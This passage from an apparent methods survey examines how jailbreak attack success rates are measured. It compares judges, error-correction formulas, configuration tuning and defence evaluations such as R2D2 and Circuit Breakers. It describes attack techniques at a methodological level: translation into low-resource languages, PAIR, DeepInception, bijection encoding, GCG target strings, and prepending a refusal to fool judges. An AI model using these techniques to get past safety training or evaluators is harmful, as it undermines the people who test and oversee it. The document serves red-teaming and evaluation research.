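The settings covered so far change what the target model writes. The judge decides whether that text counts as a success, and two judges can disagree about the same text. In an example from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B was asked for a fake news story and wrote about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two safety classifiers flagged the story for violence, while a third classifier and a prompted GPT-4o treated it as a parody.

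### Four kinds of judge

The simplest method is keyword matching, which counts an attack as a success if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A common list has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "never" and "is not". This method counts a complete answer containing "never" as a refusal and gibberish containing none of the listed phrases as a success.

A trained classifier is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned on labelled examples. Two popular ones are the HarmBench classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, and Meta's Llama Guard. What they classify as harmful depends mostly on those labels.

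A prompted language model is a general model, such as GPT-4o, that reads the request, the response and written instructions, and returns a verdict. With a scored rubric, such a model gives several ratings, a formula combines them, and the researcher then chooses the cutoff for success.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing models by attacking them. As judges, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used prompted language models and 14 used keyword matching, with some using more than one. Only five papers wrote their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none, so a reader often has to infer the definition from the judge.

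### Scoring a response with StrongREJECT

The best-known rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, in which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate useful answers from those that merely don't refuse. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It also rates how specific the response is (s) and how convincing it is (c), each from 1 to 5. Then

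score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Subtracting 2 from the sum of the two ratings and dividing by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1. Suppose the request is "How do I fold a paper plane that flies far?" and the response is "Fold the sheet in half, fold the front corners to the middle, fold down the wings and throw it gently." A judge might give 3 for specificity, since the answer has no measurements, and 4 for convincingness. The score is (3 + 4 − 2) / 8 = 0.625, which passes the usual cutoff of 0.5. With a 2 for specificity, the score would be exactly 0.5, and the response would fail if the rule required more than 0.5. The judge is instructed to pick the higher rating when unsure, which helps borderline responses pass.

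Some papers print the formula without the rescaling. *GuidedBench* (2025) averages the two ratings directly and gives their range as 0 to 5. If a researcher averaged ratings from 1 to 5 and kept the cutoff of 0.5, every response that wasn't a refusal would pass. Nguyen and colleagues found that an earlier thesis on their experiments omits the rescaling, and they say the code still needs checking. Their average scores never exceed 1, so the code probably did rescale.

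### Translation attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 requests and scored the replies with three judges, which were keyword matching, the Generation Exploitation classifier, and Qwen3 30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the replies back into English. Another, the persuasion attack, rewrote each request using persuasive techniques. The table shows the average success rate of the translation attack and three others across the three target models.

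| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3.

Nguyen and colleagues read one final Vicuna response to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. An equivalent would be answering a Zulu request for a bread recipe with "A recipe for bread". Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier often made the same mistake. It counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes, but only 19 were not bare translations, so at least 21 of its successes were.

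Each request produced four replies, one per language, and the judges did not all choose among them the same way. This difference can't explain the 2.7%, because Qwen3 scored all four replies and kept the highest score.

Which of the three judges is strictest depends on the attack. The classifier rejected every DeepInception response, while Qwen3 accepted 37% of them. Persuasion ranked seventh under keyword matching and first under Qwen3. The first-place ranking is less reliable because the same Qwen3 model also generated the persuasive prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check its judgments against.

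### Other judge comparisons

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned Gemma 2B with a cutoff of 0.5, on 5,269,564 responses from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates throughout, as expected from its stricter definition. Readers can't correct for this with a single adjustment, because the judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, and the gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. The gaps may be smaller for one-shot rates, because this test scored every prompt that an attack produced along the way, which gave each judge many chances to count a request as a success. The study had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

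*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. It reports each judge's precision, the share of responses the judge labelled as successes that people also labelled as successes, and its recall, the share of people's labelled successes that the judge also labelled as successes. These figures imply that people labelled about 270 responses, or 45%, as successes. The last two columns are calculated from the same figures.

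| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

The same responses would thus give a success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The comparison favours the classifier, because HarmBench's developers collected these responses to validate it. The prompted models were small, ran at 4-bit precision and used a prompt that Gao had not tuned. But all three received the same prompt, so the range from 3% to 36% comes from the choice of model alone.

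A judge can also create a difference between two models that human labels don't show. In Beyer and colleagues' case study of OpenAI's o1 report, the automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses to StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests as safe, compared with 78.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (p ≈ 0.004). Human labels put the two models at 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38). The judge overcounted successful jailbreaks for both models, but by more for Claude.

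### Changing only the prompt or the cutoff

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the judge's prompt, keeping the responses and the judge model fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests, with no attack applied. The 12 prompts used the same definition of harm, but some asked for a verdict on each claim in the response and others for one overall verdict. Some gave the judge an expert persona.

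DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Small changes in wording caused most of this difference. Even among prompts with the same structure and kind of framing, the rate varied by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts.

Copyright requests account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average harmful rate moved over all requests and models. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. Results on a jailbreak test without copyright requests would probably depend much less on the wording of the judge's instructions.

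Zhang also tried other judge models. Sonnet was stricter than GLM-5 when both received the same four prompts, with an average harmful rate of about 17% against 14.2%. Sonnet's average across all its prompts was lower, at 7.9%, because GLM-5 received only the four prompts that raised Sonnet's rate most.

Zhang reworded the judge's prompt but kept the same definition. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the definition changes. It gave 13 judge models new definitions of safety, such as one in which sexual content was acceptable, and the judges mostly kept applying their existing standard of harm. The main tests covered users' requests, though the paper reports a similar pattern for responses. Together, the two studies suggest that rewording a judge's prompt can change the success rate even when the definition stays the same,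 and that a new definition can leave most verdicts unchanged. A reader who has the prompt can therefore repeat the measurement but still doesn't know which definition the judge applied.

The cutoff for success matters when a judge often gives middling scores. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate GCG responses for harm from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%. With a different prompt and a scale from 0 to 10, the ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cutoff, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10.

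### How a response's style sways the judge

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of style directly. A language model rewrote 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time.

Rewriting the responses as stories caused the most judging errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate did not rise, but it wrongly flagged slightly more harmless responses. On this set, the HarmBench classifier would give an ASR of 55% for the originals and 39% for the stories, even though their content was the same.

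An attack that asks for fiction could therefore look weaker than it is. This might partly explain why DeepInception, a template that asks for fiction, scored zero under Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, though Eiras and colleagues did not test that classifier.

Adding a refusal to the start of a response has an even larger effect on some judges. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly counted as successes and put one sentence of apology and refusal in front of them. The three prompted models changed their verdict on 39% to 88% of these responses, and the HarmBench classifier on 0.4%. Two people checked 80 responses on which this or a similar harmless addition had changed a verdict, and found that all 80 were still harmful. Models sometimes apologise and then comply, so this weakness can affect ordinary tests too.

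### From judge errors to a wrong success rate

Let α be the share of responses that truly succeed. The judge detects a share TPR (the true-positive rate, or recall) of them, which adds TPR × α to the reported rate. The other 1 − α are failures, and the judge wrongly passes a share FPR of these. Therefore

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Consider two systems that are equally easy to break, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The table counts 100 responses from each.

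| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| True successes the judge detects | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Failures it wrongly passes | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. On A it mostly labels successful attacks as failures, and on B it mostly labels failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rates differ by 14 points even though the true rates are identical. Readers can't detect this if a paper reports only its judge's accuracy.

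Whether a judge overstates or understates the success rate depends on the true rate, α. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates the rate whenever α is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). With the error rates that Gao's figures imply for the HarmBench classifier, that threshold is about 86%. If those error rates held elsewhere, an attack that truly succeeded 5% of the time would appear to succeed 20% of the time, because failures misjudged as successes would far outnumber the true successes.

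### False successes accumulate over attempts

In a best-of-K test, false successes add up by the same formula as true ones. If a judge wrongly passes a share f of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have a best-of-100 success rate of about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

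Mistakes probably cluster on requests that produce many harmful-looking responses, so the actual rate is lower than the formula gives. Clustering has the same effect on the rate of true successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), shows how much this can matter for Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the tested attacks, but it ranked last after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. That correction can lower the rate too much when the judge has flagged several responses to the same request, since only one of them has to be a true success. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being a true success, and the chances are independent, five flagged responses include at least one true success 71% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several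 flagged responses per request.

Beyer and colleagues recommend having a person read the responses that the judge marked as successful, especially for attacks with many attempts. This is often practical because the person can skip all other responses and stop at the first true success for each request. It removes false successes but doesn't find true ones that the judge missed.

### Better judges and stable rankings

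Beyer and colleagues also give the case for existing judges. Language is ambiguous, no rule will cover every response, and researchers keep building judges that come closer to human opinion. The published figures show progress. In *JailbreakBench*'s 2024 comparison, the HarmBench classifier agreed with expert labels 78.3% of the time and the first Llama Guard 72.0%. On Eiras and colleagues' 100 responses, from the same collection, Llama Guard 3 reached 92% and WildGuard 93%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, about as often as *JailbreakBench*'s experts agreed with one another.

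These results are strong, but they may not carry over to other responses. WildGuard, the most accurate judge in Eiras and colleagues' first test, missed every harmful response once they added harmless text before and after each one. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on Gao's responses. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, where guessing would be 50% accurate, its accuracy on responses to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B.

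That last study deliberately used hard cases. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels, but only for responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already counted as successes, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. People counted 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful (the paper prints 78%, apparently with the two percentages swapped). Four other judges could hardly tell StrongREJECT's true successes from its false ones, and these are the responses that decide an ASR, but the study doesn't show that judges are near chance on all responses.

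Wan and colleagues found the same concentration of disagreement without filtering. Eight judges agreed unanimously on 928 of 1,040 GCG responses, but 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labeled as successes were among the 112 on which the judges split.

A more capable judge won't resolve disagreements over what counts as a successful jailbreak either. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted weapon instructions as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Another researcher could reasonably make the opposite choice in both cases.

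Some researchers may accept wrong rates as long as the ranking is right. The error formula shows when this works. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR on two systems, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 30% on both systems, a true gap of 10 points between them shrinks to 6, but their order stays the same as long as TPR exceeds FPR. The order can change when the judge's error rates differ between the systems, most easily when the true gap is small.

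All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges scored an attack that disables refusal inside the model 58 to 91 points higher than GCG. Six models ranked in similar orders under Zhang's 12 judge prompts, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were close together, swapped places depending on the prompt.

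Rankings were less stable where a judge made more errors on one system than on others. For GCG, Wan and colleagues' annotator found success rates of 4.2% on Llama 2 7B and 5.0% on Llama 3 8B, a difference well within chance. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7% because it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly ones about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it missed 14 successful misinformation attacks on Llama 3. Translation attacks are a more extreme case because many of the replies they produce have a form that rarely occurs with other attacks. A stable ranking of models on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a ranking of attacks would also be stable.

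### Correcting a rate with human labels

Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did. This corrects for false successes but not for missed ones. With the prompted Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, it lowers the ASR from 8.4% to 7.9%, although people judged 45% of the responses to be successes. Precision also depends on how often the attack succeeds. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% on a set where 45% of responses were successes, but with the same error rates it would be 24% for an attack that succeeds 5% of the time.

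Lee and colleagues use a correction from medical testing that handles both kinds of mistake. Solving the error formula for α gives

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B in the earlier example, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. For system A, it is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), which is also 0.5.

The researcher has to estimate TPR and FPR from responses that both people and the judge have labelled, and these estimates add uncertainty. Let R be the reported ASR on n responses, m₁ the number of labelled successes and m₀ the number of labelled failures. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, the standard error of the corrected rate is

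√[ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose system B's 60% comes from 200 responses, and the judge's TPR and FPR were estimated from a separate set of 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. The corrected rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 64%. The uncorrected interval, 53% to 67%, is half as wide but excludes the true rate. If the judge's TPR is close to its FPR, the correction divides by a small number and the interval becomes very wide.

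Successful jailbreaks can be rare among labelled responses. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 responses and found 48 successes. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 responses by hand. At Wan and colleagues' rate, that sample would include about five successes, which is enough to notice a judge that fails badly but far too few to estimate its true positive rate.

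Measuring the error rates on one model and reusing them for others can make comparisons misleading. For example, applying system A's rates to system B's 60% gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which widens a false gap of 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026) found a real case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions instead of jailbreaks. With shared error rates, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the less accurate of two models.

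A method called PPI++ avoids this problem because it generally needs labelled responses from each model. It starts with the success rate according to human labels on a sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on that sample. Suppose people count 48% of 100 labelled responses as successes, while the judge counts 58% of the same 100 and 60% of all 1,000. The judge's higher rate on the full set suggests that the sample contains slightly too few successes, so the estimate rises from 48% to at most 50%. The method applies less of the 2-point adjustment when the judge is a poor guide to the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with a weak judge.

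## Is the reported setting typical of the attack?

Most attacks have their own settings, such as the number of rounds, the instructions for the attacker model or the length of a suffix. Researchers often try several combinations of these settings before choosing one to report. Later papers may treat that one result as the strength of the attack.

### Picking the best of many configurations

Reporting only the best configuration raises the published success rate for two reasons. Some configurations work better than others, and the highest measured rate also tends to be inflated by chance. If nine configurations all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 requests, the highest measured rate will average about 57%. With 36 configurations, it will average about 61%. Testing them all on the same requests reduces this effect.

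Researchers can remove the luck by choosing a configuration on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) came close to this. Its attack teaches the target model a code for the letters of the alphabet and then sends the request in that code. Huang, Li and Tang explored settings on 35 HarmBench requests and reported results on 320, though the 320 may include the 35.

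A well-chosen configuration still gives the attack an advantage. In the HarmBench test, the code changed 16 letters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight for GPT-4o, so the 86.3% reported for Sonnet is the result after tuning the attack to that model. Real attackers can tune too, so this is reasonable to measure, but any tuning trials are in addition to the 20 attempts allowed per request.

### Tuning the new attack but not its rivals

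Suppose two groups unknowingly publish the same attack under different names. On a new target model, the attack succeeds between 30% and 50% of the time, depending on one setting. The second group tunes this setting for its own version and gets 50%, but runs the first group's version at its published default and gets 35%. It then reports a 15-point improvement, although the attacks are identical.

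Papers often describe such comparisons openly. *TRAP* (2026) chose its own attack's settings during development and ran four rivals with their published settings. It didn't tune any attack to a particular target model, which limits the advantage. Huang and colleagues gave PAIR as many attempts as bijection learning but describe no similar tuning for it. PAIR's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 9.7%, 77 points below bijection learning's. Tuning probably couldn't close a gap that large, but it could easily account for a gap of ten points.

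Equal budgets matter because changing the budget can reverse a ranking, as He and colleagues found, but they don't ensure that every attack is equally well tuned. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gave every attack 300 iterations and did not change the competing attacks' other settings. COLD-Attack normally runs for 2,000 iterations, so its other settings may not suit such a short run.

*Claudini* (2026) measured how much tuning can improve older attacks. Each attack had the same amount of compute to make a model produce a random string of ten tokens. An automatic search tried 100 configurations of each attack on Qwen 2.5 7B, and the researchers then tested the tuned versions on new strings and five models. The table shows the average loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the string.

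| Attack | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

With tuning, GCG, published in 2023, performed as well as the best of its untuned successors. A paper comparing TAO with default GCG would have found a clear improvement, but it disappears when both are tuned. I-GCG keeps most of its lead over GCG, so its advantage doesn't depend on comparison with an untuned baseline.

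Tuning can also make an attack worse. ADC improved on Qwen, the model used for the search, but its loss on Llama 2 rose from 6.63 to 10.89. Three of the 12 tuned attacks did worse on average than they did with their default settings. These are losses on random strings, so they don't show how much attack success rates would change.

Researchers have documented the same problem in more detail for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier papers claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning a single AdamW setting in a widely copied recipe could make training twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion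 parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because even similar optimizers worked best with very different values.

### Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report alongside the best rate. The first compares the best configuration with the average one:

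Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The second, Union Coverage, is the share of requests that at least one configuration succeeds on.

A test of PAIR on Mistral 7B used 100 HarmBench requests and nine configurations. The configurations combined three templates for the attacker model's instructions with one, two or three rounds of revision.

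| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |

The best rate is 69% and the mean is 39.7%, so the sensitivity is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. Union Coverage is 88%.

The bijection learning tests on the same model combined six values for the number of letters left unchanged with six numbers of teaching examples. The best of these 36 configurations reached 81%, but the mean was 15.9%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.803. Union Coverage was 100%.

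The 81% is therefore about five times the average rate, yet it leaves out 19 requests that other configurations broke. The best configuration's rate can overstate typical performance and also understate total exposure, because it is never below the mean rate or above the union, which is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. Suppose there are ten requests. One configuration breaks requests 1 to 5, another breaks 6 and 7, and a third breaks only 8. The best rate is 50%, the mean is 27% and the union is 80%. If the two weaker configurations had broken the same number of requests, but only ones that the best configuration also broke, the union would fall to 50% and the other two figures would not change.

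Published tests of different settings rarely show which requests each setting broke, so a table of success rates is not enough to calculate how many requests were broken by at least one setting (the union). Maple and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that readers can already learn about sensitivity from such tests.

### What goes into the mean

The mean depends on which configurations the researchers include. PAIR's mean covers runs of one, two and three rounds, so it mixes the attack's budget with the choice of template. Most of PAIR's sensitivity comes from the number of rounds, since three work better than one. An attacker who can run three rounds has little reason to stop after the first. With three rounds for every template, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity falls from 0.425 to 0.145.

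Researchers can also raise the sensitivity by adding configurations that are unlikely to work. If Maple and colleagues had added 36 configurations that always failed to the bijection test on Mistral, the mean would have halved and the sensitivity would have risen to 0.90, with no change in the best rate or the union. Their test already includes many failures, since 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded on Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues had found that weaker models can't learn the harder codes, so some of the low average may come from testing the attack on models it doesn't suit.

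The best bijection result comes from a setting that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the "encoded" request is in plain text. The table lists the Mistral results for this setting separately from the others.

| Configurations | Best | Mean | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 |
| 6 with no letters changed | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 |
| 30 with some letters changed | 28% | 6.0% | 0.79 |

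The 81% thus measures how Mistral answers a readable request after some examples, and the paper has no plain-request baseline to compare it with. The best code that changed any letters reached 28% on Mistral. The other two models also had their highest rates with no letters changed. Without those configurations, the best rate falls from 52% to 4% on Qwen and from 17% to 8% on Llama. The sensitivity on Mistral is almost the same with or without the plain-text configurations, so that measure alone would not reveal the problem.

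The best configuration in one test may be poor in another. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, found that role-play was the most effective template and authority endorsement usually the least. Maple and colleagues, using different attacker and target models, found that authority endorsement was the most effective on both of their targets.

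### A union also adds attempts

Counting a request as broken if any of 36 configurations breaks it gives the attack 36 attempts per request, compared with one for the best single configuration. To show that varying the configuration matters, researchers would need to run one configuration 36 times and count the requests broken at least once. Maple and colleagues didn't run this repeated-sampling baseline, though Chouldechova and colleagues used the same kind of control to separate the effect of decoding settings from that of extra attempts.

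Repetition could account for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues more than doubled the single-attempt success rate on every model by repeating the attack with a new random code each time, while keeping the type of code and the number of changed letters fixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, Maple and colleagues found that at least one configuration succeeded on 43% of requests, about 2.5 times the best single configuration's 17%. On Qwen with no letters changed, five of their six configurations had success rates between 33% and 39%, and chance could explain differences that small. All six together succeeded on 83% of requests, but six runs of one configuration might have done about as well.

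A union over 36 configurations also gives the judge 36 chances to pass a failed attempt by mistake.

The PAIR union involves fewer attempts than its nine configurations suggest. The three templates with three rounds already cover the full 88% of requests, so the shorter runs added nothing. A fair baseline would be three separate runs of authority endorsement, with three rounds each. If the templates' successes were independent, their union would be about 93%. The actual figure is 88%, so the successes overlapped slightly more than independence would predict, as one would expect when some requests are easier than others. This overlap doesn't show that each template has its own group of vulnerable requests.

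Chao and colleagues' results also suggest that repeated attempts with one template can achieve much of what several templates do. Their published PAIR rate of 88% on Vicuna came from 30 parallel streams that used all three templates, so it was already a union over templates. The role-play template alone accounted for 82 of those 88 successes. The 56% they report for human-written templates in the same comparison is an average over ten templates, and a union would probably have been higher. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't necessarily fair, because they had picked the ten most successful templates.

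### What attackers, defenders and benchmark designers need

An attacker who knows which configuration works best and has one attempt should expect the best rate. One who picks at random should expect the mean, and one who can try everything should expect the union. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) considers testing every jailbreak on a few requests and then using the winner, which takes fewer attempts than trying every jailbreak on every request. The researchers found an order of requests in which the first few made an inferior jailbreak look best against Llama 3.1 70B. They searched for such an order deliberately, so the result shows that this mistake is possible, not that it is common.

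A defender needs Union Coverage, the number of attempts behind it, and the list of broken requests, because patching only the requests that the best configuration broke would leave others exposed. Maple and colleagues recommend the union for this purpose. The missing baseline matters less here, because a request is vulnerable whether different configurations or repeated attempts broke it. The baseline still matters for choosing a remedy, since limiting retries may help more than blocking particular templates if repetition is responsible.

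A benchmark designer needs the best rate each attack can reach after equal tuning, measured on requests not used for tuning. Ranking attacks by their mean rate would favor dependable ones. In an example from Maple and colleagues, an attack with a best rate of 80% and a sensitivity of 0.8 has a mean of 16%, while a more dependable attack with a best rate of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2 has a mean of 40%. But researchers could raise their attack's mean by leaving its weak configurations out of the test. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of a competition between training algorithms, recommends publishing each new method with a range of settings to search and a procedure for tuning them. If attacks were published this way, a benchmark could give each one the same number of tuning trials, and the developers' choice of configuration would no longer decide the ranking.

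## Do defence results hold when the attack settings change?

Weak or untuned attacks succeed less often, so researchers who propose a defence have an incentive to test it against them. Researchers who propose a new attack gain instead by tuning it and leaving rival attacks at their default settings.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) shows how much results depend on the attack, even at equal budgets. Every test used the same 100 requests, the same judge and 15 responses per request. One set of optimised prompts succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 and 100% of requests to Llama 3. Another set, from an attack called DSN, succeeded on 97% for Llama 2 and 30% for Llama 3. An evaluator with only the first set would have called Llama 2 nearly unbreakable. But the plain requests, also repeated 15 times, succeeded 7% of the time on Llama 2, so the first set did no better than no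 attack, which suggests that it didn't suit the model.

Stopping an attack early can have the same effect. In the GCG tests described earlier, a version of Llama 2 7B with extra safety training looked robust until the researchers allowed both more steps and more responses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *The Attacker Moves Second* when they trained an attacker model against a defence. Its early prompts failed, but midway through training it began to find ones that worked. If they had stopped before then, they would have recorded the defence as robust.

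Their attack was adaptive, meaning they adjusted it to the particular defence. Most published tests of defences instead reuse old jailbreak prompts or run a standard attack such as GCG unchanged.

### R2D2 and the fixed target string

The developers of *HarmBench* also built a defence, R2D2, by training a model against GCG. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each of 500 training rounds, they improved eight of these prompts with five GCG steps, then updated the model to resist them. If p is the probability that the model begins its response with GCG's target string, one part of the training loss is

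−log(1 − p)

This part shrinks as the target string becomes less likely. A second part rewards a fixed refusal.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to a model with the R2D2 defence, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, which had been among the hardest models to break. Every other attack in the benchmark also succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against a similar model without the defence. But the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP.

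Beyer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the target strings. R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same strings, such as AutoDAN, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on a particular opening. The 5.9% may therefore reflect more reliable refusal of harmful requests, a lower chance of starting an answer with "Sure, here is", or both. Testing with a different target string would help to separate these effects.

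### Overlap between training and test data

Beyer and colleagues extend this argument to data in general. They write that a model trained on the prompts and target strings of one dataset, then tested on the same or similar data, will look more robust than it is.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They cite the blog-post test described earlier, in which several models with extra safety training had an extremely high loss on a "Sure, here's" opening. Three of the training methods were Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful answers, and latent and continuous adversarial training (LAT and CAT), which train a model against disturbances to its internal values. The request was harmless, so good judgement about harm can't explain the high loss, which probably comes from training data with similar openings.

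But the test used only one prompt, didn't measure attack success rates, and didn't compare familiar requests with new ones. It shows how overlap could inflate measured robustness, but it doesn't show by how much. A direct test would train a model on half of a request set and compare attack success rates on the two halves.

Attacks can also overlap, as R2D2's training shows. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore recommends further testing with attacks that the developers held back from training, to check whether the protection generalises, and with a new attack adapted to the finished defence, to check whether the weakness has simply moved.

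### Human testers and automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, Scale AI, 2024) tested four defences applied to Llama 3 8B. It compared human testers with six automated attacks on 240 HarmBench requests. "Any of six" counts a request as jailbroken if at least one of the automated attacks succeeded on it.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six | Human testers |
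|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

CYGNET's zero success rates for automated attacks come from its developers' own paper, because the model is closed and Li and colleagues could not run those attacks on it. The automated results ranked CYGNET above Circuit Breakers, but human attackers broke CYGNET more often than Circuit Breakers.

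The gap may reflect differences in setup as well as human skill. Up to three testers worked on each request, for up to 30 minutes each, and they could use several conversational turns and choose among three temperatures. The automated attacks had a single turn and used HarmBench's default settings. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing the two. However, human reviewers and a GPT-4o filter checked the testers' successes, so false successes are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

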